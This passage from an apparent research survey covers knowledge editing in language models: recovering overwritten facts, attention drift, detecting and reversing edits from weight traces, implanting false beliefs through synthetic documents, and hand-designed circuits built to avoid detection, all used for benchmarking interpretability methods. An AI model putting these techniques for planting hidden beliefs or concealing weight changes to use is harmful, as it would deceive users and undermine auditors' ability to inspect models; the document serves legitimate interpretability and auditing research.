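Baser and colleagues applied their masks to unedited models, where there is no edit to reverse. In GPT-2 XL, correct recall of facts fell from 21.7 percent to between 4.4 and 14.3 percent, depending on which editing method the mask came from. The loss was smaller in GPT-J, and recall in Llama 3 8B stayed within about 4 percentage points of the original. These results count against the idea that the mask promotes true answers in general, but they also confirm that it can damage the model it is applied to.

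The best evidence that edited models retain their old answers comes from experiments that don't change the edited weights. Baser and colleagues trained 16 vectors to place before a prompt, using the same vectors for every fact. With this prefix, edited models returned to their original top prediction for 80 percent of unseen edits, averaged over three models and five editing methods. The prefix doesn't contain the original answers, so the models must still be able to produce them.

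The prefix appears to work largely by changing the key $k$. An edit $D$ adds $Dk$ to the layer's output, and the prefix shortened this vector by 82 percent in GPT-2 XL, 87 percent in GPT-J and 64 percent in Llama 3 8B. The final states of the edited and unedited models at the last token had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 when both received the prefix, and between 0.66 and 0.80 without it. But weakening the edit is not enough to recover a fact, because the vector shrank by a similar amount when the prefix failed. The prefix also raised the recall of unedited GPT-J from 33.0 percent to between 51.5 and 62.1 percent, so it helps models state facts in general as well as bypass edits.

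Old answers can return without any training. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) often recovered them just by splitting the same text into different tokens.

Whether an edit "overwrites" a fact depends on whether you mean in one layer or in the whole model. ROME makes $W'k = v$, so the edited layer no longer produces its old output for that exact key. It still produces most of its old output for other keys, and the weights in every other layer are unchanged. It is fair to say that the model as a whole suppresses the old fact, but these experiments don't show whether a recovered answer comes from the edited layer or from others. The survival of old knowledge may also help explain why edits often fail to update related facts.

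### Does an edit need excessive attention?

The fall from 98 to 38 percent is weaker evidence of necessity than it seems. In GPT-2 XL, each entry of the edited layer's output is a weighted sum of 6,400 neuron activations. Even the most heavily masked entry kept a quarter of its weights, which could in principle still produce the required value for a single key. ROME's formula instead spreads the update over the whole matrix, and the mask then deletes part of it. The test shows that ROME works poorly with the mask, but another edit to the same layer might succeed.

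Attention weights provide more direct evidence. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied edits such as moving the Eiffel Tower to New York. The edited GPT-J tended to answer "New York" even when asked for the tower's colour. On such questions, the model preferred the true answer 79.7 percent of the time before editing, 11.9 percent after ROME and 17.4 percent after MEMIT. Its score on the usual specificity test, which never mentions the edited subject, fell only from 82.4 to 79.5 percent after ROME.

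Wang and colleagues found that the wrong answer was more probable when individual heads' attention to the subject's last token had changed the most, a change they call *attention drift*. To test whether drift caused the errors, they copied the unedited model's attention weights into ten consecutive layers of the edited model. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54.0 percent on one set of questions and by 89.6 percent on another. This is good causal evidence that drift spreads the new answer to prompts where it doesn't belong.

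They then added a penalty during editing that kept the worst-affected heads close to their original attention. Across five models, this greatly reduced the errors and lowered edit success by only 0.19 percent. If edits needed excessive attention, the penalty should have stopped many of them from working. The attention of other heads could still change, so the result does not completely refute Holmov and colleagues. But it fits the two-term formula, in which a head can pass on the new value with its ordinary attention weights. Edits need later heads to attend to the subject, but the excess attention seems to be mostly a side effect.

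### Edits that revert

Certain prompts can make an edited model return to its old answer. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call such edits *superficial*. They placed text about the old answer, such as its Wikipedia summary, before the question. With the summary, Llama 3 8B Instruct reverted in 55 percent of test cases after ROME, 53 percent after MEMIT and 73 percent after AlphaEdit. These figures do not estimate how often edits revert in general, because Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which at least one of three editing methods had already failed.

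Xie and colleagues also looked for where in the network the old answer returns. At the subject's last token, the added text weakened the new answer in early layers, but the old answer still ranked below it. The old answer overtook the new one in later layers, at the end of the prompt. When they silenced the attention heads that most strongly promoted the old answer, its average probability after ROME edits fell from 57.2 to 35.6 percent, and the new answer's rose from 16.5 to 20.7 percent. They found the same pattern in two Qwen2.5 models.

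Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads encode the old knowledge. They decompose each head's output matrix into directions and show that a few of them correspond to the old answer. But the input determines how strongly the head uses each direction, and here the input contains the old answer, so the heads may just be copying it. The prefix that Baser and colleagues trained avoids this problem because it is the same for every fact.

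### Which components support the new answer

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, compared successful and failed edits in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, using about 50 of each per editing method. For a component with output $c$, added to a residual stream $h$ at the last token, they computed its contribution to answer $y$ as

$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h),$$

then subtracted the same quantity in the unedited model. Attention in the middle and later layers provided most of the increase for the new answer, which agrees with Holmov and colleagues. MLP layers added almost nothing to it in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in Llama 2.

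The two studies differ on what happens to the old answer. Holmov and colleagues found that MLP layers above the edit behaved much as they had before it, whereas Cao and colleagues found that attention and MLP layers both suppressed the old answer in the middle of the network. Part of this difference may come from the choice of measure. Holmov and colleagues used logits, but a log-probability also falls when a competing answer's logit rises. Suppose there are only two possible answers, with logits of 2 for the old and 0 for the new. Raising the new answer's logit to 4 lowers the old answer's log-probability by exactly 2, although its logit has not changed. Competition with the new answer can't be the whole explanation in GPT-2 XL, where the MLP layers reduced support for the old answer but barely promoted the new one.

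Cao and colleagues saw a similar attention pattern without editing the weights, when they stated the new fact in the prompt along with examples. The model may therefore ordinarily use the later heads to bring an answer to the end of a prompt, and an edit would then rely on the same heads.

Further evidence that this route matters comes from Cao and colleagues, who shifted activations towards those for the new answer without editing any weights. In GPT-2 XL, shifting attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 produced the new answer in 98 percent of 120 cases. Shifting MLP outputs in the same layers succeeded in 3 percent, and shifting attention outputs in layers 0 to 25 succeeded in at most 18 percent.

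### What this means for a known location

We know where a ROME edit is written, but nobody chose which attention heads carry its effect to the end of the prompt. ROME optimizes the value vector through all the later layers, so it finds a vector that those layers happen to respond to. Identifying the heads requires patching experiments on the edited model, and the results may not transfer to another model, since the attention jumps occur at different depths in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2.

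Some planted mechanisms depend much less on later layers. Oskin wrote a neuron that makes the model predict token B after token A. The neuron acts at the position where the model predicts B, so its output can reach the logits without relying on another head, although later layers may still alter the result. When Oskin tried to install the same kind of association in attention, the edit needed roughly eight times the strength and worked only at scattered depths.

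The addition modules by Sah and Rivadeneira Quintero go further, because they calculate the answer themselves and write it where the model gives its output. The added parts carry out almost every step between the digits and the answer. The "krypton" edit changes only one matrix and relies on unedited heads to bring the answer to the end of the prompt.

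## How planted weights differ from learned ones

A planted mechanism is a fair test for interpretability methods only if it is about as hard to find as a learned one. An edit that stands out from the surrounding weights may be easy to find for reasons that don't apply to learned knowledge. One difference is the excess attention described above. Researchers have also measured how visible an edit is within its matrix, how much the edited weights grow over many edits, how widely the model uses the new fact, and how much the edit distorts what the model already represents. Some of these differences occur with any edit, while others depend on the editing method.

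### Traces in a single matrix

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, asked how much an edited model reveals to someone who can't compare it with the original. They split the edited matrix into its *singular components*,

$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i\, p_i q_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots,$$

where component $i$ detects the input direction $q_i$ and writes along $p_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$, its singular value.

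A strong edit will appear among the first components of the edited matrix. Any update $D$ that changes the output for key $k$ by $r$ must satisfy $Dk = r$, so its largest singular value is at least $\|r\|/\|k\|$. If the update is much stronger than anything in the original matrix, it becomes the new top component almost unchanged. In the earlier two-by-two example, ROME's update has a singular value of 1.84, while both singular values of the original matrix are 1. The rows of the update and the rows of the new top component have a cosine similarity of 0.89.

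For real ROME edits, this similarity was 0.98 in GPT-2 XL, 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3 8B, where the next few components resembled the update more closely. The comparison covers just one of the two vectors that make up a rank-one matrix, so a better test is to remove the top components and run the model. Youssef and colleagues did this for 310 edits, removing up to 15 components, and counted an edit as reversed if the model's next token matched the unedited model's.

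| Host model | Reversed after removing one component (%) | Highest share reversed (%) | Components removed for that result | New answer still given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 94.5 | 11 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9 | 62.9 | 13 | 26.1 |

Removing an edit was easier than recovering the old answer. After the removal, GPT-J gave neither the new answer nor the original one for about 18 percent of the prompts. However, removing 15 components from edited Llama 3 models left their performance on six language tasks about the same.

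Someone without a prompt about the subject can also recover the new answer from the edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues fed the model five meaningless tokens, inserted one edited matrix after another, and trained the other weights in that layer until the model produced each edit's new object. After training on 600 known edits, the model produced the new object for relations absent from the training edits in 99.7 percent of cases in GPT-2 XL, 94.4 percent in GPT-J, 91.2 percent in Llama 3 and 87.5 percent in Qwen2.5. An investigator could recover "Glasgow" without knowing that the edit concerned Gazi University, but would first need hundreds of known edits to the same model.

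The traces an edit leaves depend heavily on the editing method. MEMIT edits in Qwen2.5 were still readable in 91.2 percent of cases, although removing components reversed at most 54.9 percent of them. With AlphaEdit, the same kind of reader recovered only 1.9 percent of new objects in GPT-2 XL and 2.8 percent in Llama 3. Reversing 64 percent of AlphaEdit's edits in Llama 3 required removing 2,162 of the 4,096 components in each edited matrix, so the updates were probably no stronger than many of the matrix's ordinary components.

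Youssef and colleagues attribute this partly to AlphaEdit's projection and partly to the fact that AlphaEdit doesn't make the new answer excessively probable. The second explanation fits poorly with the results in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found that facts written into GPT-2 XL with AlphaEdit had an average probability of 0.98, the same as with a batch version of ROME. Evidently, an edit can have an unusually strong effect on the output without being easy to spot in the weights.

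The effect of a ROME update also depends on the host model. In the two GPT models, more than 80 percent of the update's rows point in the same direction, so adding it makes the rows of the weight matrix much more alike. For one relation in GPT-2 XL, the average similarity between rows rose by a factor of more than 175. In Llama 3, about half of the update's rows point in one direction and half in the opposite direction, and no such increase appears.

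### Growth over many edits

Repeated edits increase the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of the matrices they change. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, Gupta and colleagues found that the norms had grown to more than ten times their original values with MEMIT and about twice with AlphaEdit. The matrices in neighbouring layers had not changed. Before the edits, layer 8, the last edited layer, supplied about 1 percent of the total length of the vectors that components add to the residual stream. Its share rose to 7 percent with AlphaEdit and almost 40 percent with MEMIT.

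They call this growth *importance hacking*, because larger outputs let the edited layers override the rest of the network. To test whether the growth causes damage, they added a penalty on the distance between the edited and original weights. The penalty only adds a multiple of the identity to the matrix that MEMIT inverts. Efficacy after 10,000 edits rose from 49.7 to 85.7 percent, which is good evidence that unrestrained growth causes much of the damage.

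Weight norms can also grow during ordinary training, so growth alone is not a sign of editing. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) found such growth in Llama 2 7B during further pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, and during both full and LoRA fine-tuning. In those cases the matrices grew together, whereas editing enlarges a few and leaves the rest unchanged. The resulting imbalance also changed the states that later layers received. After 2,000 ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, the residual stream at layer 40 was about half its original length, and classifiers that had distinguished the states of different layers almost perfectly began to confuse them.

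Liu and colleagues explain why the growth speeds up. If the covariance in ROME's formula is replaced by the identity, the squared norm after edit $n$ is exactly

$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2},$$

where $v_{\text{old}}$ is the layer's present output for the key. The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the output it replaces. In the two-by-two example, the new value has a squared length of 9, the old output 2 and the key 2, so one edit raises the squared norm from 2 to 5.5.

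The next edit then starts from a larger matrix, which produces longer outputs, and the search for a new value tends to make them longer still. In experiments, the average squared lengths of old and new values both rose roughly in proportion to $\|W\|^2$, with slopes $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$, and the slope for new values was steeper. If $1/\|k\|^2$ is about $K$, each edit multiplies the squared norm by roughly

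$$1 + K(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}),$$

apart from an added constant. The factor is greater than 1, so growth is exponential.

Their 2026 remedy, Norm-Anchor Scaling, rescales values as described earlier, using a length measured from trial edits on the original model. The factor becomes $1 - K s_{\text{old}}$, which is below 1, so the norm approaches a limit. Average edit success rose from 51.9 to 89.3 percent. But even with stable weights, edits can still affect other subjects. After the full stream of 20,877 CounterFact edits in Llama 3, specificity was 60.4 percent, compared with 89.8 percent for the unedited model.

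Another remedy restricts the direction of the update instead of its length. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt weight matrices in Llama 3 from only their strongest components. Components making up 5 percent of the sum of the singular values recovered about 62.6 percent of the model's performance on general language tasks. Over 2,000 MEMIT edits, the strongest directions gradually rotated until almost perpendicular to the originals, and performance collapsed as they did. Their method, REVIVE, expresses each update in terms of the original matrix's singular directions and removes every part that reads from or writes to the strongest ones. With REVIVE, MEMIT kept an efficacy of 83.5 percent on zsRE after 10,000 edits in Llama 3.

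Youssef and colleagues removed the top 15 components from a single Llama 3 matrix with little effect, which qualifies the claim that general abilities depend on these directions. The network can apparently compensate for losses in one layer better than for damage that builds up across several. REVIVE doesn't necessarily hide an edit, because a large enough update outside the protected directions would still form its own top component.

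Better methods can therefore prevent most of the growth, but the change will still be concentrated because the edit is confined to a few matrices.

### Whether the new fact reaches related questions

A model can often use a fact it learned in pretraining to answer other questions. An edit should have similar consequences, known as *ripple effects*, but it isn't always clear what they should be. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh et al., 2025) gives the example of changing basketball's most valuable player of 1998 from Michael Jordan to Reggie Miller. The edited sentence alone doesn't determine whether the model's other answers should now also place Miller on Jordan's team, the Chicago Bulls.

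Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided this ambiguity by describing each false fact in several paragraphs, including its background and consequences. They implanted 24 such facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Some were plausible news events, some were subtle technical errors, and others were plainly absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

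- AlphaEdit, after a language model had turned the description into a list of single-sentence edits.
- A system prompt, chosen as the most convincing of 20.
- LoRA fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Three kinds of question tested how far each fact spread. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the first kind included a request to write code for a smart oven. The second was about less direct effects, such as those on safety rules in commercial kitchens. The third required a multi-step estimate, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

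AlphaEdit did poorly on all three kinds of answer. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest. The synthetic documents and the system prompt both led the model to use the false facts in all three kinds of answer, except for many of the absurd facts.

The methods also differed in how well the facts withstood challenges. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns. Facts from synthetic documents usually survived, while those from AlphaEdit or the system prompt did not. In a smaller test with six facts in the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 extra tokens of reasoning made almost no difference to facts from synthetic documents.

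The gap has causes besides the difference between formulas and gradient training. The synthetic documents gave the model far more varied information than AlphaEdit's list of sentences did. Slocum and colleagues found that this variety was a major reason the documents worked, since fine-tuning on paraphrases of the original description generalized less well. AlphaEdit also had to write many claims about the same topic, so edits with a shared subject could conflict.

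Gradient training doesn't always produce natural-looking facts either. Researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using 20 false facts, 20 true ones they had implanted and 20 they had not. They trained each classifier on 59 facts and tested whether it could tell if the remaining one was true. The classifiers identified most implanted falsehoods, but failed on documents about events after the model's training data ended and on three of five sets about earlier events. For the less plausible facts, the classifier seemed to rely partly on features related to hypothetical situations and to how normal a text was, so a detectable difference does not prove that the model treats a fact as false.

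### Damage to existing representations

An edit can also disturb facts that the editor did not mean to change. To study this, Nishi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 artificial entities arranged in three rings. In each training fact, one entity was one to four places from another in a given direction. The model learned to infer facts missing from its training data and to combine relations, and its internal representations also formed rings.

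They then used ROME to change single facts. Replacing an answer with one a single place away lowered recall of other facts by about 2 percentage points. At two places the loss was about 67 points, and at three it was about 76. Accuracy on combined relations, a simple form of multi-step reasoning, fell even further. Edits that corrected the model's own mistakes also lowered recall, by about 22 points on average.

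Plots of the edited models showed that the rings had become distorted or had broken up, which Nishi and colleagues call *representation shattering*. They measured it by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before and after an edit:

$$R = \frac{\|D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}\|_F}{\|D_{\text{before}}\|_F},$$

where each matrix $D$ holds those distances. $R$ rose from about 1.8 for edits of one place to about 28 for edits of four. Across corrective edits, it accounted for 90.5 percent of the variance in lost accuracy. The link between distance and $R$ also appeared with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, so these methods do not avoid the problem.

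The cause is less certain. A false fact is inconsistent with the ring whether it is one place off or four, but only the longer moves did serious damage, so inconsistency alone can't explain the damage. Longer moves probably also need larger weight changes, which could both distort the rings and reduce accuracy. Comparing the edits with random updates of the same size would help separate these explanations.

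A single edit to a large language model rarely lowers its score by close to 76 points. Nishi and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They tested an extreme case, using MEMIT to write 36 contradictory false statements about the order of the twelve months into the model. As the new answers moved from one month off to three, the ring that the months form in the model's representations became more distorted, and accuracy on a general reasoning benchmark gradually fell.

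### Designed modules and learned circuits

Modules built from added parts avoid most of these side effects, but their structure is often unlike anything a model has learned. By contrast, Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, describe a learned circuit that three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters use to classify sentences when a prompt gives examples with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". About twenty attention heads in the middle layers record the class of each example at its label. About ninety heads in later layers find the examples that match the new sentence and copy their labels.

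This circuit is highly distributed. In Qwen3-4B, no head directly contributes more than 0.2 nats to the answer, where one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in relative probability. Removing any single head from the intact model causes a loss of at most 0.14 nats. Sah's arithmetic module raised the logit of each answer token by at least 66, so ranking components by their effect would reveal it immediately.

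The learned circuit is redundant, but its heads aren't interchangeable. When Gao and Gao removed 17 of the 20 most important reading heads and amplified the other three, they recovered only part of the loss. The circuit also includes about two dozen heads that work against the label seen most recently. A designer who wanted correct answers would have little reason to add so many small contributions, some of which oppose each other.

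The learned circuit also has a gate, but it is leaky. When no label appears twice in the prompt, the reading heads mostly attend to the first token and copy very little, but Qwen3-4B still gives one of the labels on 10 percent of such prompts, and Llama 3.2 3B does so on 67 percent. Rivadeneira Quintero's gates output exactly zero in the corresponding situation, which makes the planted parts safer for the host model but also gives them an unusually sharp boundary.

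Separate dimensions also protect the host model, though Lindner and colleagues consider them unrealistic. Not every design needs them, since Rivadeneira Quintero's modules write to the host's existing stream.

Sah's module also needs more numerical precision than most learned computations, as its errors in 16-bit arithmetic showed. The task accounts for some of this, because a slightly wrong carry gives a wrong number, while a small error in a learned circuit's output often leaves the most likely word unchanged.

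### A hand-written induction circuit

The strongest evidence that designed weights can replace learned ones comes from the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 127 million parameters on 100 million words of English. They replaced its tokenizer, embeddings and output matrix, then trained it on another 30 million words. The model reached a perplexity of 70.9, compared with 88.4 for one that started from random weights.

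Most of the advantage of starting with the whole trained model came from an induction circuit. Copying the first layer and six attention heads into a random model recovered 79 percent of this advantage, while copying the first layer with six random heads recovered 37 percent. Fittschen and colleagues then wrote an induction circuit into a random model by hand, using measurements of the learned circuit but none of its weights. After the same further training, this model reached a perplexity of 70.5, recovering 102 percent of the advantage.

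The hand-written heads copy the learned ones closely. One pair has to attend to the preceding token whatever the text says. Since RoPE rotates queries and keys at many speeds, a head whose query and key are the same at every position gives a token $\Delta$ places back the score

$$\ell(\Delta) = \sum_p A_p \cos(\theta_p \Delta - \varphi_p).$$

Here $\theta_p$ is the speed of rotation $p$, and the designer chooses the amplitude $A_p$ and the phase $\varphi_p$. For the fast rotations, setting $\varphi_p = \theta_p$ puts the peak at $\Delta = 1$. The slow rotations hardly change over short distances, so they can subtract nearly the same amount from every score. If that amount equals the fast rotations' score at $\Delta = 2$, only the preceding token has a positive score.

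The learned head does the same thing. Without its slow rotations, its average attention to the preceding token falls from 0.99 to 0.75. Sah had independently used negative weights on some rotations to stop an arithmetic head from reading the wrong token. A design that looks artificial can therefore match one that gradient training finds.

The table compares the two versions. The values for heads are average attention to the intended token, and the values for the hand-written circuit were measured before any further training.

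| Part of the circuit | Learned | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer heads that copy the current token | 1.00, 0.66, 0.59 | 0.81, 0.45, 0.46 |
| Constant share of the first MLP layer's output | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Heads that attend to the preceding token | 0.99, 0.96 | 0.97, 0.99 |
| Heads that find what followed an earlier occurrence | 0.70 (one of four) | 0.77, 0.81, 0.79, 0.74 |

The constant in the second row gives the preceding-token heads an input that does not depend on the text. Half of it comes from 132 of the layer's 2,688 neurons in the learned model, and from 288 in the hand-written version. Fittschen and colleagues spread it this way by slightly adjusting random weights while keeping their overall scale, so the circuit has no exact zeros or unusually large values that would reveal it.

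Learned circuits aren't always as redundant as the one Gao and Gao describe. When Fittschen and colleagues replaced the first layer and the six heads in the trained model with random weights, only 6 percent of its advantage remained. Lack of redundancy is therefore weak evidence that someone designed a circuit, at least in a small model.

The model in this experiment was easier to edit than those in the other grafts because it was randomly initialized and had no existing abilities to protect. The 30 million words of further training could also have repaired flaws in the hand-written weights, and perplexity was the only measure of success. A head start's benefit also fades. After 300 million words, the model that began with learned weights was less than 1 percent better than the one that began with random weights, which had by then formed its own induction circuit.

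## Testing interpretability methods on planted mechanisms

To test an interpretability method on a planted mechanism, a researcher hides the write site from the method and checks whether the method finds it. The method gets the edited model and a set of prompts, usually in pairs that differ only in whether they call on the mechanism. It returns a list of components or connections, or a score for each one.

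The editor should choose where to make each edit at random where possible. If every edit were in a middle MLP layer, an interpretability method that always returned middle MLP layers would look accurate. ROME allows a random choice of layer because it works at nearly every layer of GPT-J.

### Precision, recall and AUROC

*Precision* is the share of the reported components that belong to the planted mechanism. *Recall* is the share of the planted mechanism's components that the method reports. Both depend on how many components the method reports. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this by using the method's full ranking of components. It is the probability that a randomly chosen planted component ranks above a randomly chosen other component, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.5.

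AUROC can make a method look better than it is when the planted mechanism is very small. Suppose an edit changes one neuron out of 10,000, and the method ranks 100 others above it. The AUROC is 0.99, but someone working down the ranking would inspect 100 unedited neurons before reaching the edited one. A single planted component also gives only one rank, so a benchmark needs many separate edits.

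### An invented example

A hypothetical model has 100 components that a method could report. An editor changes one neuron so that the model gives a new answer, and four unedited attention heads carry the neuron's output to the end of the prompt. The method reports the edited neuron and three of the heads. The table shows percentage scores for this report and two other possible ones, both when only the write site (the neuron) counts as correct and when the whole route (the neuron and all four heads) does.

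| Components reported | Precision, write site | Recall, write site | Precision, whole route | Recall, whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron and three heads | 25 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Neuron only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Three heads only | 0 | 0 | 100 | 60 |

AUROC changes much less. If the method ranks the four heads first, third, fourth and twentieth, and the neuron second, its AUROC is 0.99 for the write site alone and 0.97 for the whole route.

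Only patching experiments can identify the heads, so if the method under test also relies on patching, scoring it against those heads partly compares patching with itself. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to any reference derived from an attribution method. A reasonable compromise is to treat the write site as ground truth and exclude from the count any heads that patching confirms. The first report in the table would then have 100 percent precision.

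Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, propose a way to distinguish components that contain a change from those that only pass it on. It requires two models with the same architecture, a base model and a tuned model that shows the behaviour more strongly. The experimenter copies the weights of one component $c$ from the tuned model into the base model and computes

$$E_w(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with tuned } c) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})},$$

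averaged over prompts, where $F$ measures how strongly an internal state linked to the behaviour is present. In the invented example, copying the edited neuron would give 1. Copying any of the heads would give 0, because their weights are the same in both models, although activation patching would show that they have an effect.

For a single edit, subtracting one model's weights from the other's is simpler than weight patching. Weight patching becomes useful when training has changed weights throughout the model, as instruction tuning does. In Llama 3.2 3B, Sun and colleagues studied the instruction to answer in capital letters. Activation patching mostly selected attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching selected neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little of it, and restoring the neurons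 recovered much more. This is good evidence that the heads pass on a signal that starts elsewhere, but there is no independent record of where in the model instruction tuning put the behaviour. An editor could have such a record for a known mechanism by planting it in the tuned model, among the model's other differences from the base.

### Large weights instead of a mechanism

Some edits leave traces in the weights that learned mechanisms do not, so a method might detect an edit without identifying what it does. Decoy edits can test for this. For a ROME edit, a decoy could be a second rank-one update of the same norm, written for a subject that the test prompts never mention. The decoy adds almost nothing to the layer's output on a test prompt whose key is nearly orthogonal to the decoy's key under $C^{-1}$, but the editor should check that it leaves the answers unchanged. If the method detects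 decoys as often as real edits, it is probably responding to the size of the weights.

Boglioni and colleagues, who trained facts into preset weights, also trained a classifier on the model's components to detect traces of the planting. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing. The planted weights therefore did not stand out much, at least to this classifier.

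### A second route to the answer

The host model may already be able to produce the planted mechanism's answer in another way. In Sah's main test, the Qwen model solved 47 percent of the arithmetic problems before receiving its module. On those problems, a method that attributed the edited model's answer to the host's own arithmetic components might be correct.

Researchers can reduce this problem by testing the unedited host first and keeping only the prompts it gets wrong. They should also run the discovery method on the unedited host. Components that the method finds both before and after the edit probably belong to general processing of the prompt.

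A further control is to remove the edit and check that the behaviour disappears. Researchers can delete added parts, but they should restore changed weights to their original values, because setting them to zero would also destroy what the layer did before the edit. If the model still gives the planted answer afterwards, the write site does not contain everything that produces it.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

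More than one circuit in a network can perfectly reproduce the same behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every possible circuit. In one network, which computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each, many different circuits gave the right output by themselves, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for each in the network. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly under intervention, each in more than one place.

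The same problem affects language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examines 75 text-copying circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but swapping their internal representations showed no difference in what they computed. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of their performance. Repeating the search with tokens of similar frequency also gave different circuits.

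Low recall in a single run may mean only that the algorithm returned one of several equivalent circuits. Repeating the search with different prompts and random seeds shows how much the result varies. Removing the planted components then shows whether the model still performs the task without them.

Faithfulness is an unreliable way to choose among candidate circuits. Geng and colleagues built pairs of equally large circuits by altering the known circuits of ten InterpBench models. With replacement signals from other prompts, the circuit with worse behaviour scored higher on faithfulness in 0.7 to 16.3 percent of pairs, depending on the task. With zeros instead, the rate reached 70.2 percent. On one task, zero replacement also gave the worse circuit the higher score in 71.7 percent of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In those cases, the higher-scoring circuit agreed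 with the intact model 61 percentage points less often, on average. A known write site avoids this problem because it does not depend on the choice of replacement signals.

### When the scored unit differs from the edited one

ROME usually changes the output weights of every neuron in one layer. If every changed neuron counts as correct, picking neurons from that layer at random gives a precision of 100 percent. A fairer score weights each neuron by its share of the edit. Since the update is $r b^\top$, neuron $u$ adds $b_u k_u\, r$ to the layer's output for the edited key $k$, and the condition $b^\top k = 1$ makes the shares $b_u k_u$ sum to 1. In the earlier two-by-two example, the shares are 0.2 and 0.8, so a method that reported only the second neuron would find 80 percent of the planted effect. In a real layer some shares can be negative, and the researcher should report those separately.

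The known circuits in InterpBench list whole components, but Geng and colleagues scored connections, so they had to convert one to the other. Because keeping only the connections drawn in the circuit diagram could have lost part of what a component contributed, they kept all outgoing connections from each component in the circuit and checked that the outputs matched.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that the measured similarity of two circuits can depend heavily on whether attention heads or connections are compared. They trained transformers to predict steps in formal proofs and compared circuits from an ordinary model and one with 75 percent of its weights fixed at zero. The two seemed to share many of their ten highest-scoring attention heads, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu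 broke ties at random. Overlap between groups of connections was low throughout and sometimes close to a random baseline.

A benchmark should fix the scored unit before running any method, break ties at random, and report the score that random guessing gets with the same unit.

### Small models with a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained new transformers to follow known programs. Of the benchmark's 86 models, 85 implement Tracr programs, and one implements a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers found in GPT-2 small. That circuit completes sentences like the one about Mary and John.

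Training assigns each step of the program to particular attention heads or MLP layers. It then uses *interchange interventions*, which replace one variable in the program with the value it would have on another input and make the matching replacement in the transformer. The loss penalizes any difference between the program's output and the transformer's.

This does not prevent the transformer from also using components outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues therefore added the loss

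$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; M_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big),$$

where $y_b$ is the correct output for input $b$, and $M_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the transformer's output when a component $V$ outside the circuit takes its activation from input $s$. Training continued until replacements inside the circuit always had the effect the program predicted and replacements outside it never changed the validation outputs.

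This is strong evidence of which whole heads and MLP layers contain the mechanism, but only for inputs like those in the task. Components outside the circuit may still contribute a constant, because exchanging equal values has no effect. The weights resemble those of ordinary trained models much more than Tracr's do, since most of Tracr's are zero. However, each Tracr-based model performs a single task, unlike a pretrained host.

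Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models to distinguish methods that earlier tests had not clearly separated. ACDC, which removes connections when doing so has little effect, outperformed a method that learns a mask over whole components. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, did poorly. A version with integrated gradients, which takes gradients at several points between the original and patched activations, was competitive with ACDC.

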